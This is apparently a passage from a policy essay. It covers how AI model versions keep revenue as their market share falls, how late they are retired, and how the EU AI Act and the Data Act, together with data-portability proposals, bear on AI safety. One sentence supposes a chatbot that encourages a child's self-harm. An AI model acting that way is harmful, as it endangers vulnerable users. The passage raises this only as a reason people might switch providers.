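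In a growing market, a model version can lose most of its share but little of its revenue. *The Economic Depreciation* followed 28 frontier versions that were still on sale after a year. Their median share of tokens had fallen by 91%, but their median revenue had fallen by only 8%, because the platform's total revenue had grown about twelvefold. An unfixed flaw in a version with a tiny market share could therefore still affect nearly as much paid use as it did at the start.

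Retirement ends that remaining use, but it usually comes late. Developers announce a version's withdrawal after a median of eleven months, when it has about a fortieth of its peak share, and stop serving it after sixteen. Demirer and colleagues also found that fewer models had disappeared from OpenRouter than one might expect. Developers seem to set these schedules to save money and avoid annoying customers, which has little to do with how dangerous an old version is.

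A developer could retire a version early if it has a serious flaw. Most customers would probably move to the developer's next model, judging by Kim's GitHub records, and so stay under its policies. But a shorter notice period would break more applications, and some customers would leave. When Verint was forced to move from Claude, it ended up using an open-weight model for most of the work. If a filter can fix the flaw, the developer can use one instead and avoid that risk.

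### Laws that count users

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds listed in an annex, including its number of registered end users and its reach among businesses. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market once a model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users there.

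In the exposure formula, training compute is a rough stand-in for h, and the number of users for s. Using both makes sense because a compute threshold alone could miss a model like Popular, and a user count alone could miss Strong.

Registered users are a poor measure of reach for open-weight models. People who download one may never register with its developer, and those who use it through a host are the host's customers. A popular closed model could pass 10,000 business users while a more widely used open-weight model appeared to have none. Waiting for proof of reach can also take too long. If a version's share starts to halve within months of its launch, regulators may finish their work as customers leave for the next version. They could instead forecast a new model's reach from the developer's earlier models.

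### Laws that make switching easier

The EU's Data Act is meant to reduce the cost of leaving a cloud provider. Since September 2025, customers have been able to leave with no more than two months' notice, and the old provider must normally help complete the move within 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for switching. The rules cover "data processing services", which include the cloud platforms where many companies rent AI models and may include some of the models' own APIs.

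The Act helps most with fees, contracts and stored data. It can't make a prompt written for Claude work equally well with Gemini. It also exempts suppliers' trade secrets, so a company that has fine-tuned a closed model can take its training examples with it but probably not the altered model.

EU privacy law gives individuals the right to receive the personal data they gave a company in a form that other software can read. That right should cover what a person typed into a chatbot, but it may not cover the conclusions the chatbot drew about them, which could be the most useful part of its memory. American proposals have gone further for other products. The ACCESS Act, which senators first introduced in 2019, would have required communications platforms with more than 100 million monthly American users to let people move their data and communicate with users of rival services. A version for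 chatbots might require companies to export full conversations, memories and settings.

The safety argument for such rules is that they let people leave a product they consider dangerous. A parent who learns that a chatbot encourages self-harm shouldn't have to choose between keeping it and losing two years of a child's schoolwork. Easier switching also means that a developer with a bad safety record loses more customers, if they can find out about it.

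The same rules would let people leave a model with strong safeguards because it refuses their requests. Some would have harmless reasons, such as writing violent fiction. Others would be vulnerable people looking for a chatbot that agrees with them, and portable memories would make the new chatbot feel familiar from the first day. In 2025, users demanded the return of GPT-4o, which showed how strongly people can prefer a model's manner to its developer's judgement.

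Portability would probably help ordinary users more than criminals, because few criminals need a legal right to export their chats. A criminal group with a large collection of agent instructions might benefit more, but it can usually copy those files itself.

Easier switching could also affect how much developers spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a theoretical model of developers and the firms that buy from them. When there are several developers, the model requires some difficulty in switching, because otherwise they would compete on price until none of them made a profit from its customers. As long as some difficulty remains, the model implies that better alternatives, including open-weight ones, change how developers and customers divide the gains but not how much is invested. If that is right, a law that makes switching easier without removing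 all the difficulty need not reduce spending on safety. This result comes from a sketched extension of the theory, and nobody has yet tested it against what developers spend.
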